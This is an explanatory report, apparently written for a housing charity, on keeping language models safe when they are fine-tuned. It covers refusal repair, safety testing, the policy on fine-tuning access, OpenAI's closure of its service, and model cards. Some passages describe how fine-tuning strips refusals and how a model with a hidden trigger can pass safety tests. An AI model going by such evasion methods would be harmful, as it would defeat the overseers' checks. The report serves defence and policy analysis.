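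On Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, this method kept attack success rates comparable to those of the starting models, and task scores stayed competitive. It suits a developer who can choose the training method and wants to avoid weakening safety training by accident. It needs access to the model's internal states, so customers of a fine-tuning service could use it only if the provider offered it. It also depends on having found the right directions, and an adversary with the weights can fine-tune without the penalty. The charity's easiest way to limit updates is still to choose a good learning rate and batch size.

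### Repairing the model afterwards

If fine-tuning leaves most of what a model needs to refuse in place, a small correction should bring refusals back. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that one example can be enough. They used a search to choose it from 256 harmful requests with refusals, then trained the fine-tuned model on it for ten passes. These are their attack success rates for models fine-tuned on a harmless task, summarising conversations:

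| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Summarising scores changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPT-4.1, where the service required at least ten examples, the repair cut the rate from 12.4% to 0%. For a Llama 2 model, the repair took about a minute of computing time.

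Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of the loss on refusals, which is concentrated in a few directions almost opposite to the weight changes made by harmful training. One example is therefore enough to push the weights back along those directions. As the table shows, the repair returned each model to roughly its starting level or slightly below. Mistral's model still gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of the requests because it was not very safe to begin with.

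It is also possible to repair a model without training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, calculate a refusal direction r from the starting model, based on the difference between its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. They then change some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices so that an output h becomes

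h + βr, with β = α (r · Πh)

Here α sets the strength of the repair, and Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. A harmful request should produce a large β and a strong push towards refusing, while a question about a boiler should produce a β close to zero.

The method improved refusals in medical, legal and financial models, and Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in refusals of safe requests. In a preliminary test without Π, on a medical version of Llama 2, the repair cut the success rate of an automated search for adversarial prompts from 31% to 4%. Before the repair, the medical model had given no harmful answers to 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so a developer who tested only such requests would have missed the problem. The repair slightly raised the success rate of another attack, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

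Repair is a good way to restore safety training that was lost by accident, because it takes few resources and doesn't require the developer to have planned ahead. The charity should repair the model after all other fine-tuning, since any later fine-tuning could undo the repair, and then check that the model still answers awkward but legitimate questions.

A hosting service can also use repair against adversaries, by repairing every customer's model before hosting it. Zhang and colleagues brought the success rate of attacks on Llama back to 0% even after deliberately harmful training had raised it to 95.5%. But nobody can make the owner of a downloaded model repair it, and an owner who wants a model without refusals won't choose to do so.

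### Tests before release and monitoring afterwards

Developers need to test the finished model for safety, whichever safeguards they have used. Testing takes time but doesn't reduce task performance, because it doesn't change the model. A fine-tuning provider can refuse to host a model that fails. For open-weight models, Qi and colleagues suggest that licences could require a safety test, though this would affect only developers who comply with them.

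Passing a test limits how high a model's failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests, the true rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level. It could be much higher for other kinds of requests or in other languages.

An adversary can also fine-tune a model to pass the safety test. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their standard requests, low enough to pass for a small, accidental loss of safety training. The rate rose to 63.3% when the same requests contained a hidden trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Repairing every model regardless of its test result may help, since the one-example repair also brought a Llama model with a hidden trigger from 92.7% back to 0%.

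Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, for example with a separate filter on requests and answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and the filter stops 90% of those answers, only 0.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. That assumes the model and the filter fail independently, but a request worded to mislead the model may well mislead the filter too. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters on requests to block many attacks but not all. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

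A simpler form of monitoring is to have a caseworker at the charity read every draft before it goes out. This would stop a threatening letter to a neighbour and catch wrong advice about debt, which a filter for harmful content would probably let through. It takes staff time, though, and a caseworker who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. An automatic filter applies the same check to every message, but it might block a reply to a tenant who has written that her partner is threatening to kill her, so the charity should send blocked messages straight to a person.

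## Whether users should be allowed to fine-tune

No safeguard works against everyone, so a provider also has to decide whether to let other people fine-tune its models at all. One decision is whether to publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. If the provider keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and the provider has to decide whether to run a fine-tuning service and who may use it.

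In the Stanford University policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that offering fine-tuning for a closed model and releasing a model's weights have more in common than the debate over open and closed models suggests. OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high risk as long as the provider ruled out dangerous uses, checked for misuse and took reasonable precautions. One such precaution was training the model to refuse harmful requests, but customers could cheaply undo that training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Such a service therefore brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open-weight one.

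The brief sometimes calls the risks the same, which is too strong. Someone who removes a hosted model's refusals still has to use it through the provider, which can filter the answers or delete the model.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting fine-tuning has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals.
2. Providers cannot reliably prevent this.
3. Removing refusals causes real harm that would not otherwise happen.
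4. Restricting fine-tuning prevents that harm at an acceptable cost.

The strongest evidence is that fine-tuning can remove safety training cheaply. The best-known figures may be out of date, since they come from a service as it was in 2023 and providers have added protections since. But those protections don't apply to open-weight models, and the Waterloo and FAR.AI researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested in 2026.

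Providers probably can't reliably prevent users from removing a model's safety training. Henderson and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that advanced attacks can overcome many defences even when the provider controls the training, and the UK AI Security Institute's later work on checks of individual examples points to the same conclusion. But removal could still be rare and short-lived on a well-run service, which can screen uploads, repair each model after training, filter its answers and close accounts. The service only has to be less useful to a criminal than an open-weight model that someone has already altered.

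The premise about real harm is the least certain. Its critics can point out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by early October 2026. Its defenders can answer that attacks take time to trace and that next year's models will be more capable. Both arguments have merit, and the premise is most plausible for tasks that the model does well and freely available models do badly.

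Whether restricting fine-tuning is worthwhile depends partly on how many harmful users would switch to another model. Suppose a fine-tuning service has 10,000 customers, ten of whom want to remove a model's refusals in order to do harm. If the provider closes the service, eight of the ten switch to an open-weight model that suits them just as well, and two give up. The other 9,990 customers lose an average of £2,000 each, or about £20 million in total. Closing the service is then worthwhile only if the two who gave up would have done more than about £10 million of damage each, on average.

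Restricting fine-tuning is easiest to justify for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe and has no close substitute. Someone who got real help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than most fraudsters. If a close substitute existed, people who wanted to misuse the model could switch to it, so the restriction would prevent less harm. Honest customers could switch too, so they would also lose less from the restriction.

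### The case for access

People who want access to fine-tuning mostly cite their own work. OpenAI says that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service between August 2023 and April 2024. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer describes using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters because prompting and retrieval did not produce a consistent personality. Another worries that general models are never accurate enough for every profession. These are anecdotes, but both customers were already paying for fine-tuning and had a reason to look for something cheaper.

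Another reason to allow fine-tuning is that it can improve a model's performance in a particular language. AIwire (2024) reports that SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4 on telecom conversations in Korean. Compared with a general GPT-4, the quality of conversation summaries rose by 35%, accuracy at recognising what a customer wanted rose by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Newer general models may have closed much of the gap in Korean, but they are less likely to have closed it in languages with few speakers, where a provider has little commercial reason to try. Fine-tuning for a language can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did when the Google model lost many of them in Portuguese.

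Privacy is a stronger argument for access to open-weight models than for access to services. OpenAI tells customers that fine-tuning lets them train on sensitive data without including it in every request. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that customers' data never leaves AWS's secure environment. With either service, the charity would be sending tenants' messages to another company. Henderson and colleagues accept that a safer service may also be less private.

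The argument from competition is that whoever controls the weights decides what a model is good at. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), an essay about OpenAI's decision to close its service, argues that the big AI companies push their models towards a handful of uses. They also train the models to work with their own harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The essay describes a developer, Mario Zechner, who struggled to get a GPT model to behave as he wanted in Pi, an open-source harness. One developer's trouble is weak evidence of a general problem, and the essay acknowledges the counterargument that strong coding and reasoning will solve most other problems. But an outside developer who can't adjust the weights has to wait for the provider to care about the same problem.

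Independent research depends on access too. Qi and colleagues were able to discover how easily GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals because OpenAI let the public fine-tune it, and Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment needed the same kind of access to GPT-4o. If only the provider can fine-tune a model, nobody else can find such problems, and the provider may not want to publish them. Henderson and colleagues propose guidelines for researchers and a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they test models responsibly. They want guidelines partly because some researchers had published detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites.

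### Risk beyond existing alternatives

Supporters of access also argue that only the risk beyond existing alternatives should count. If n people attempt something harmful, a share s₀ succeed with the best tool they can already get, and a share s₁ would succeed with the newly available model, the extra harm is

n (s₁ − s₀) h

where h is the average harm from each success. The total harm, n s₁ h, is larger, but restriction can't prevent the part that would happen anyway.

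The principle is sound, but it doesn't always favour access. If Anthropic let anyone fine-tune Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, some customers might train away its refusals on cybersecurity. Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted version without those safeguards, suggests what they would gain. It scored about 24 points higher than GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, on ExploitBench, the test of building working attacks. It had no advantage on CyberGym, the test of finding security flaws. For building attacks, at least, the principle gives Anthropic a reason not to let everyone fine-tune the model.

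The risk from a new open-weight model is better judged against models people could already download and alter than against the best closed models, because a closed model that refuses to help is of little use to an attacker. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on ExploitBench when Z.ai published it, but it scored about 33 points higher than GLM-5.2, which was already available to download, on somewhat different versions of the test. That is a larger increase than releasing the weights of Claude Fable 5 would add now.

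Closed models also have imperfect safeguards, which raises s₀. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open-weight model of similar ability would add almost no risk. The argument therefore favours companies that follow over whichever company moves furthest ahead. It also has a weakness when companies take small steps. If five releases each improve on the last by 5 points, each can pass as a minor addition, but together they add 25. A regulator could avoid this by measuring each release against what was available on a fixed date, although the comparison would then include some risk that banning the latest model couldn't remove.

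Allowing customers to fine-tune the older closed models that most services offer probably adds almost no risk from malicious users. CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. Someone who removed GPT-4.1's refusals would usually get a worse tool than they could download for free, and the provider could see what they did with it.

Accidentally losing refusals is a separate case, because the charity isn't trying to remove them. If it couldn't use a fine-tuning service, it might fine-tune an open-weight model instead and still lose some refusals, with no provider to check the result.

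### Partial restrictions

A provider can also allow fine-tuning with conditions, such as serving only customers it has verified. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only. Google uses similar vetting to control access to some models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, only customers approved under its Fairwind Program can use the cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4. Verification deters people who don't want the provider to know who they are. It doesn't prevent accidents, and it may shut out small charities and independent researchers who have no contact at the company.

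Tracing misuse after the fact excludes fewer people. Since November 2026, companies that resell Gemini or build it into their own products have been able to attach an anonymous label to each end user's requests. Google can then act against one abuser without cutting off all the product's users. A fine-tuning service could do the same for the users of each customised model.

Restricting which fine-tuning methods customers can use offers limited protection. Google Cloud says its reinforcement service trains only a LoRA adapter, but small adapters can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Replacing supervised examples with reinforcement doesn't help much either, because the customer still decides which answers the grader rewards. Microsoft pauses reinforcement jobs when they reach $5,000, but the customer can resume them, and Qi and colleagues' attack cost far less than that. Limits on the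 learning rate and the number of passes through the training data would do more to prevent accidents, but would hinder customers whose tasks need unusual settings.

A service could require every customer to add some safety examples to their training data. This can make a model refuse harmless requests, which would be a bigger problem for a company that fine-tunes a model to recognise abusive messages than for one that wants product descriptions. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies kept their safety measures private even when they released their models. They argue that providers should share these measures so that customers of both closed and open models can restore refusals after fine-tuning.

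Of these measures, requiring a test before deployment probably achieves the most for the effort. It will catch many accidents, though not bad behaviour that a customer has hidden behind a trigger. Even human review may be feasible. If a provider's customers trained 200,000 models, spending ten minutes on each model's test results would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year. Most models would need less than ten minutes.

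The last option is liability: making the people who fine-tune a model pay for harm it causes. Honest developers would then have a reason to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that the training has removed safety measures. They want providers to warn customers that this can happen. Providers should give that warning before customers are held liable, since it is hard to blame a customer for a risk that the provider knew about and didn't mention. Liability has less effect on criminals who hide their identity, and a charity with £200,000 in reserves can't pay for £5 million of damage. For very large harms, liability works only alongside insurance or some control before deployment.

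### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is ending access for nearly everyone, but its stated reason is not safety. It opened its service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and extended it to a newer model a year later, in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Then, in May 2026, it told customers that it was closing the service in stages. OpenAI gives the dates for the closure and for the retirement of the models behind it:

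| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled removal of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
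| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with fine-tuned versions |

In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. As a result, the company said, it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety.

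Some customers suspected other motives. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and a contributor to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that it was short of computing power. Neither offered evidence. But safety is unlikely to have been the main reason, because Microsoft still lets invited customers fine-tune GPT-5, and anyone can fine-tune OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

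The stated reason is plausible, since better prompting does reduce the need for fine-tuning. Sawers reports that Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, says a few companies with their own specialist teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while most other developers now improve the software around the model. If Voss is right, there is still demand for fine-tuning, but a self-service product for small customers may no longer be worth running.

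The remaining customers may be affected more by the retirement of the starting models than by the end of training. OpenAI plans to retire every model on its August 2026 list of models that customers could fine-tune by 14 January. Someone who finished training on 6 January would normally have eight days to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team.

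OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models it is shutting down that day. Customers can't transfer their fine-tuning to it, because the old adjustments fit only the old weights. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add new models to its fine-tuning service. Customers can keep their training examples and use some of them in prompts, or train a different company's model on them. In the forum thread about the closure, one customer asked whether the money and computation spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

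### What other companies offer

OpenAI's closure does not mean that fine-tuning services are disappearing. The table gives examples from the companies' own lists, which change often:

| Company | Closed models | Open-weight models | Date of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Llama 3.1 | June–November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | – | July 2026 |
| Amazon | Four of its Nova language models | Llama 3.1 to 3.3, gpt-oss, Qwen3 | March–August 2026 |
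| Microsoft | o4-mini; GPT-4o for existing customers; GPT-5 by invitation | gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B | February–June 2026 |
| Together AI | – | Llama 3.1, with the largest version on request | July 2025 |

Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. Google Cloud opened supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash as a public preview in June 2026, and made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November. It advises customers to start with prompting, and to fine-tune only if prompting falls short and they have at least about 100 labelled examples. The service also fine-tunes open models, either in full or with LoRA, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

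Anthropic's offer is much narrower. Sawers mentions that customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon, but AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Amazon offers more choice among open-weight models. Its SageMaker service, which runs the hardware for the customer, added 12 of them in March, including gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

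Microsoft sells several of the models that OpenAI is retiring. Existing customers can keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. Microsoft had already promised to keep fine-tuned models running for a time after it retires their base models. That could matter to users of GPT-4.1, which Microsoft planned to retire on 14 October 2026. Fine-tuning GPT-5 is more restricted. Microsoft (2026) describes reinforcement fine-tuning of that model as "gated" even after the trial period ended.

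Specialist companies also run fine-tuning services for open-weight models. Together AI's 2025 list, *Fine-tuning Models*, shows that customers could fine-tune the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 directly, but had to contact the company about the 405-billion-parameter version.

Most of the closed models that anyone can fine-tune are small, fast or old. Google announced several Gemini 4 models in its November release notes without mentioning fine-tuning for them, and Anthropic's newest models are missing from Amazon's list. Whatever the companies' reasons, the strongest closed models are largely off limits for fine-tuning and weaker ones are open to most customers, which is roughly what someone counting only the extra risk would recommend.

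The charity can't start with OpenAI now, because it has never fine-tuned a model there. It could send its 3,000 labelled messages to Google and train Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google will retire that model one day too. An open-weight model would probably take more work to set up, but if the charity keeps a copy of the weights and the adapter, no company can switch the finished model off.

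## What to record about a fine-tuned model, and what is recorded

If the charity keeps its own copy of the model, staff may still be using it after the person who trained it has left. A caseworker might then ask why the model keeps missing messages from one group of tenants. Or the provider might announce a fault in the starting model, and the charity would have to work out whether its version has the same fault. The finished weights don't show who labelled the examples or how many other runs the charity discarded, so somebody has to record these details at the time.

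### Four documents and the questions they answer

The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. It states what the model is for, how well it works and when not to use it. The datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, is the equivalent for a dataset and records who collected the data, why and how. Bender and Friedman's data statement is a narrower format suited to text, and records whose language the dataset contains and who labelled it. The charity would use it to state that most of its messages are emails from fluent writers.

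An AI bill of materials documents a model's origins, training data and dependencies, according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026). The idea comes from software, where companies keep lists of the components in each product. If a component turns out to be faulty, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it. Ajibode and colleagues report that few organisations have adopted AI bills of materials and that tools for them are scarce.

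### What a fine-tuned model needs as well

A fine-tuned model is a modified version of another model, so its record has to describe what changed. It has to include the exact version of the starting model, safety and bias scores from before and after fine-tuning, the new data, the people who labelled it, the training settings and the runs that the developer discarded.

Developers can follow the usual templates and still leave out much of this information. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, provides a model card template that marks the line for the starting model as optional (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025, *Model Hubs and Beyond*). Mitchell and colleagues' template has a place for how much a model's scores vary, where a developer could report results from different seeds. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, sorted 48 long,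 detailed cards for popular models into that template. The place for variation in scores was empty in 34 of them, and all but four lacked results for combinations of groups, such as older women.

Suppose the charity ends up with one model that both labels messages and drafts replies. Its card could be as short as this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Labels tenants' messages and drafts replies. A caseworker reads every draft before sending it |
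| Starting model | The provider's 8-billion-weight assistant, version 2.1, from the provider's own account, 2 November 2026; checksum attached |
| Data | 2,400 labelled messages, 92% of them emails, and 2,000 caseworkers' replies |
| Labellers | Five caseworkers, one of whom labelled 1,100 messages. On 200 messages that two of them labelled separately, they agreed on 176 |
| Settings | LoRA at rank 8, learning rate 0.0001, four passes, seed 2 |
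| Runs | 27, of which the charity discarded 26. Accuracy on the selection messages averaged 88% and ranged from 85% to 91% |
| Final accuracy | 89% on 300 messages that played no part in the choice |
| Urgent messages missed, fluent English | 20 of 150 before training, 12 after |
| Urgent messages missed, learner's English | 33 of 150 before training, 30 after |
| Harmful requests answered | 2 of 200 before training, 26 after |
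| Not tested | Text messages; any language except English |

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one number in the file, the code will almost certainly change too, so the charity can confirm years later that it still has the same starting model.

The two rows on missed urgent messages could reveal biased labels. They come from a test of 150 urgent messages from older records, each in a fluent version and a learner's version with the same right answer. Training reduced the misses in both versions, but the gap between them grew from 13 messages to 18, or from about 9 percentage points to 12. The accuracy score would not reveal such bias, because the same caseworkers labelled the training and test messages.

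A change of five messages could easily be due to chance, so it does not prove that the labels are biased, but it is a reason for the charity to check them. The row on labellers shows that one caseworker supplied 1,100 labels. The charity could retrain the model without those labels and see whether the gap shrinks.

The row on runs would reveal a lucky random seed, because it gives the average score across all 27 runs (88%) as well as the best (91%).

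The row on harmful requests reveals lost refusals only because it includes a figure from before training. The model answered 2 of the 200 requests before fine-tuning and 26 after, which means that the fine-tuning caused the problem, so the charity should repair the model or change the fine-tuning settings. If the model had answered 26 both times, the problem would have come from the starting model, and the charity should look for a different one. The charity has to use the same requests and the same judge each time, since safety scores depend on both.

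The table would not reveal a fault that nobody tested for, such as bad advice on a subject missing from the training data. The last row at least stops a reader from assuming the model works for text messages.

### What developers record

*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reported that good documentation practices were not widespread, even among the most popular models and datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022, 21,902 of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face had a card with any content. By October, 32,111 of 74,970 models (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024).

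Liang and colleagues used software to search the cards for keywords that indicate each standard section:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked. Even these figures overstate the quality of the cards, because a keyword search counts a section whether or not it is useful. In one limitations section, the developer reasonably warned that the model might have the same biases as the BERT model it was based on, but didn't say how large those biases were or whom they affected.

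Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, collected data on 159,132 models in February 2023. They counted dataset tags automatically and read 389 model cards by hand, chosen from the most downloaded models of each type, to see whether they discussed bias. They concluded that developers disclosed little about training data, bias or licences. Popular models tend to have fuller cards, so the typical model was probably documented less well than those they read. They also found software projects whose own licences might conflict with those of the models they used.

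The study most relevant to the charity's labelling model is by Kadasi and colleagues, who examined the 500 most downloaded models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four annotators checked each model's card for 39 items. The cards of 96% of the models contained nothing about bias, risks or limitations, 68% had nothing about the training data and 59% had nothing about the training settings. For 23% of the models, the annotators couldn't work out what the labels meant, because the outputs had names such as "Label 1" and no key. But the top 100 models account for over 99.99% of the downloads in this category, so many of the incomplete cards belong to models that hardly anyone uses.

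Kadasi and colleagues also accuse about 88% of developers of overstating their models' performance, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Most cards did not identify the test data behind the reported score, so the researchers tested the models on well-known datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news instead. A model that scores 85% on one set of reviews will often do worse on tweets, and its developer may have reported the 85% honestly. The result does show that a score is of little use to readers who don't know which test produced it.

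More recent cards may be better, although the evidence is thin. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. These shares are much higher than the 17.4% Liang and colleagues found for limitations, but the sample was small and the categories differed, so the comparison can't show a trend. The cards also used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a charity comparing five possible starting models might have to look for the same fact under a different heading in each card.

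Dataset documentation is often incomplete too. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. A developer who fine-tunes on an obscure dataset, perhaps because it is the only one in the right language, will often have little documentation to consult.

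Disclosure of training data has become less common among the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but less than 40% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%. Part of the change comes from large chat and image models replacing many of the small text classifiers that dominated early downloads. But a developer who fine-tunes a popular model is now less likely to be able to find out what it was trained on, or whether its licence permits the planned use.

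### Tracing a model's ancestors

A model's lineage is the recorded chain of models and datasets it descends from. The charity's chain might run from a pretrained model to the provider's assistant to the charity's own version. Chains on Hugging Face can be longer, because people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, merged or compressed. If 80% of developers named the model they started from, independently of one another, only 51% of four-model chains would be complete, because three of the four models were built from an earlier one.

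*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) found a named parent in only 53.5% of 191,375 Hugging Face repositories sampled in May 2026. This figure somewhat understates how often parents are recorded, since some models in the sample are original and have no parent. Even when a name is given, it may not identify the parent. When an expert checked 200 research papers about small or adapted models, 79% contained enough evidence to identify a family of models, such as Llama, and only 28% contained clear evidence of a single main parent. Models in the same family can differ greatly in safety training, so knowing the family doesn't establish whether the charity's model started from one that refused harmful requests.

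Lu and colleagues propose a record with seven fields: the kind of model, the form in which people can download it, its relation to its parent, the strength of the evidence for that relation, the associated paper, the released files and the licence. Their example is MobileLLM-R1-360M, a small reasoning model. Its Hugging Face entry names MobileLLM-R1-360M-base as the parent, so the relation is "fine-tuned from" and the evidence is explicit. If the only evidence had been the word "Llama" in a paper, the record would have had to show that the claim was weak. The record has no fields for safety scores or labellers, so it would supplement the charity's card but could not replace it.

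Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. The obstacles they mentioned most often were information scattered across several sites (54.0% of publishers and 42.1% of users) and undocumented starting models (40.0% and 45.3%). When respondents learned of a flaw in a parent model, they relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing its dependencies.

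Checking the weights themselves is possible when both models are available to download. Let W be a matrix from the claimed parent and W′ the matching matrix from the fine-tuned model. The tester calculates

D = W′ − W

If the developer used LoRA at rank 8, D is the product BA, which has at most eight independent directions. The difference between two unrelated matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 would almost certainly have 4,096. (Rounding when the developer saves the model adds a little noise, so the pattern is only approximate in practice.)

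Full fine-tuning doesn't leave this pattern, but it usually changes the weights only slightly. A tester can treat each matrix as a long list of numbers and measure the angle between W and W′. If W has length 100 and D has length 1 and is at right angles to W, the cosine of that angle is 0.99995. For two unrelated random lists of 16.8 million numbers, the cosine would typically be within about 0.0005 of zero, so the tester could easily tell the two cases apart.

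A high cosine similarity between two models' weights doesn't show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or what data they were trained on. Someone could also hide a model's origin from a simple comparison by reordering its internal units in a way that doesn't change its answers. Customers of a fine-tuning service can't make the comparison because they can't see the weights.

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users verified a starting model by reading its tags and card, the most common method. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. About 14% of each group used software for tracing lineage, and they reported that it wasn't robust. An easier option for the charity is to keep its LoRA adapter in a separate file. The starting model's file then stays unchanged, and anyone can compare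 its checksum with that of the provider's original.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this question. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. If T is the average for the models with new cards and C the average for the others, the estimated effect is

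(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that affected all the models, such as a drop in downloads during a quiet week. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately by this measure.

The experiment shows that a card can affect whether people choose a model, but it did not test whether a card makes the model's use safer. A long card might attract people to a model with a serious bias, or put off people who would have misused it. Download counts also don't show whether a reader heeded the warnings or just copied the example code.

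*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cards and metadata of popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The cards of the most downloaded 10% had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%, and included more code examples. Whether a model's metadata named a dataset or reported test results had a negligible association with its popularity. These findings are only correlations, and developers of popular models may have more time to write. But the findings give developers who want more downloads little reason to measure bias.

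Users rarely complain about bias either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 widely used models. Access and licensing came up 137 times, getting the model to run 121 times, and documentation and tutorials 72 times. Bias and content moderation came up four times. These counts are a poor guide to how much harm bias does, because the people who post there are mostly developers. A tenant whose message the charity's model wrongly labels "routine" won't open a thread there, and probably won't know a model was involved.

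Missing information puts off some careful users. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 31.6% of users listed incomplete or unclear documentation among their top three worries about reusing a model. Some described searching other sites, running their own tests and, if doubts remained, switching models. A good card saves them that work but doesn't guarantee a good model. Among Kadasi and colleagues' 500 models, a card's completeness had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's download rank but at most 0.23 with the model's accuracy on any of their tests.

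### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Developers mainly blame a lack of time for incomplete cards. Of the publishers who answered Ajibode and colleagues' question about barriers, 64% said that deadlines always or often prevented complete documentation, and 38% said the same about the technical difficulty of capturing every detail. Yet Liang and colleagues' cards took only 40 minutes each to write, on average. The tests behind a card take much longer, but the charity would need to compare its model with the starting model even if it published nothing. Reconstructing the 26 discarded runs a year later, however, would take a lot of extra work.

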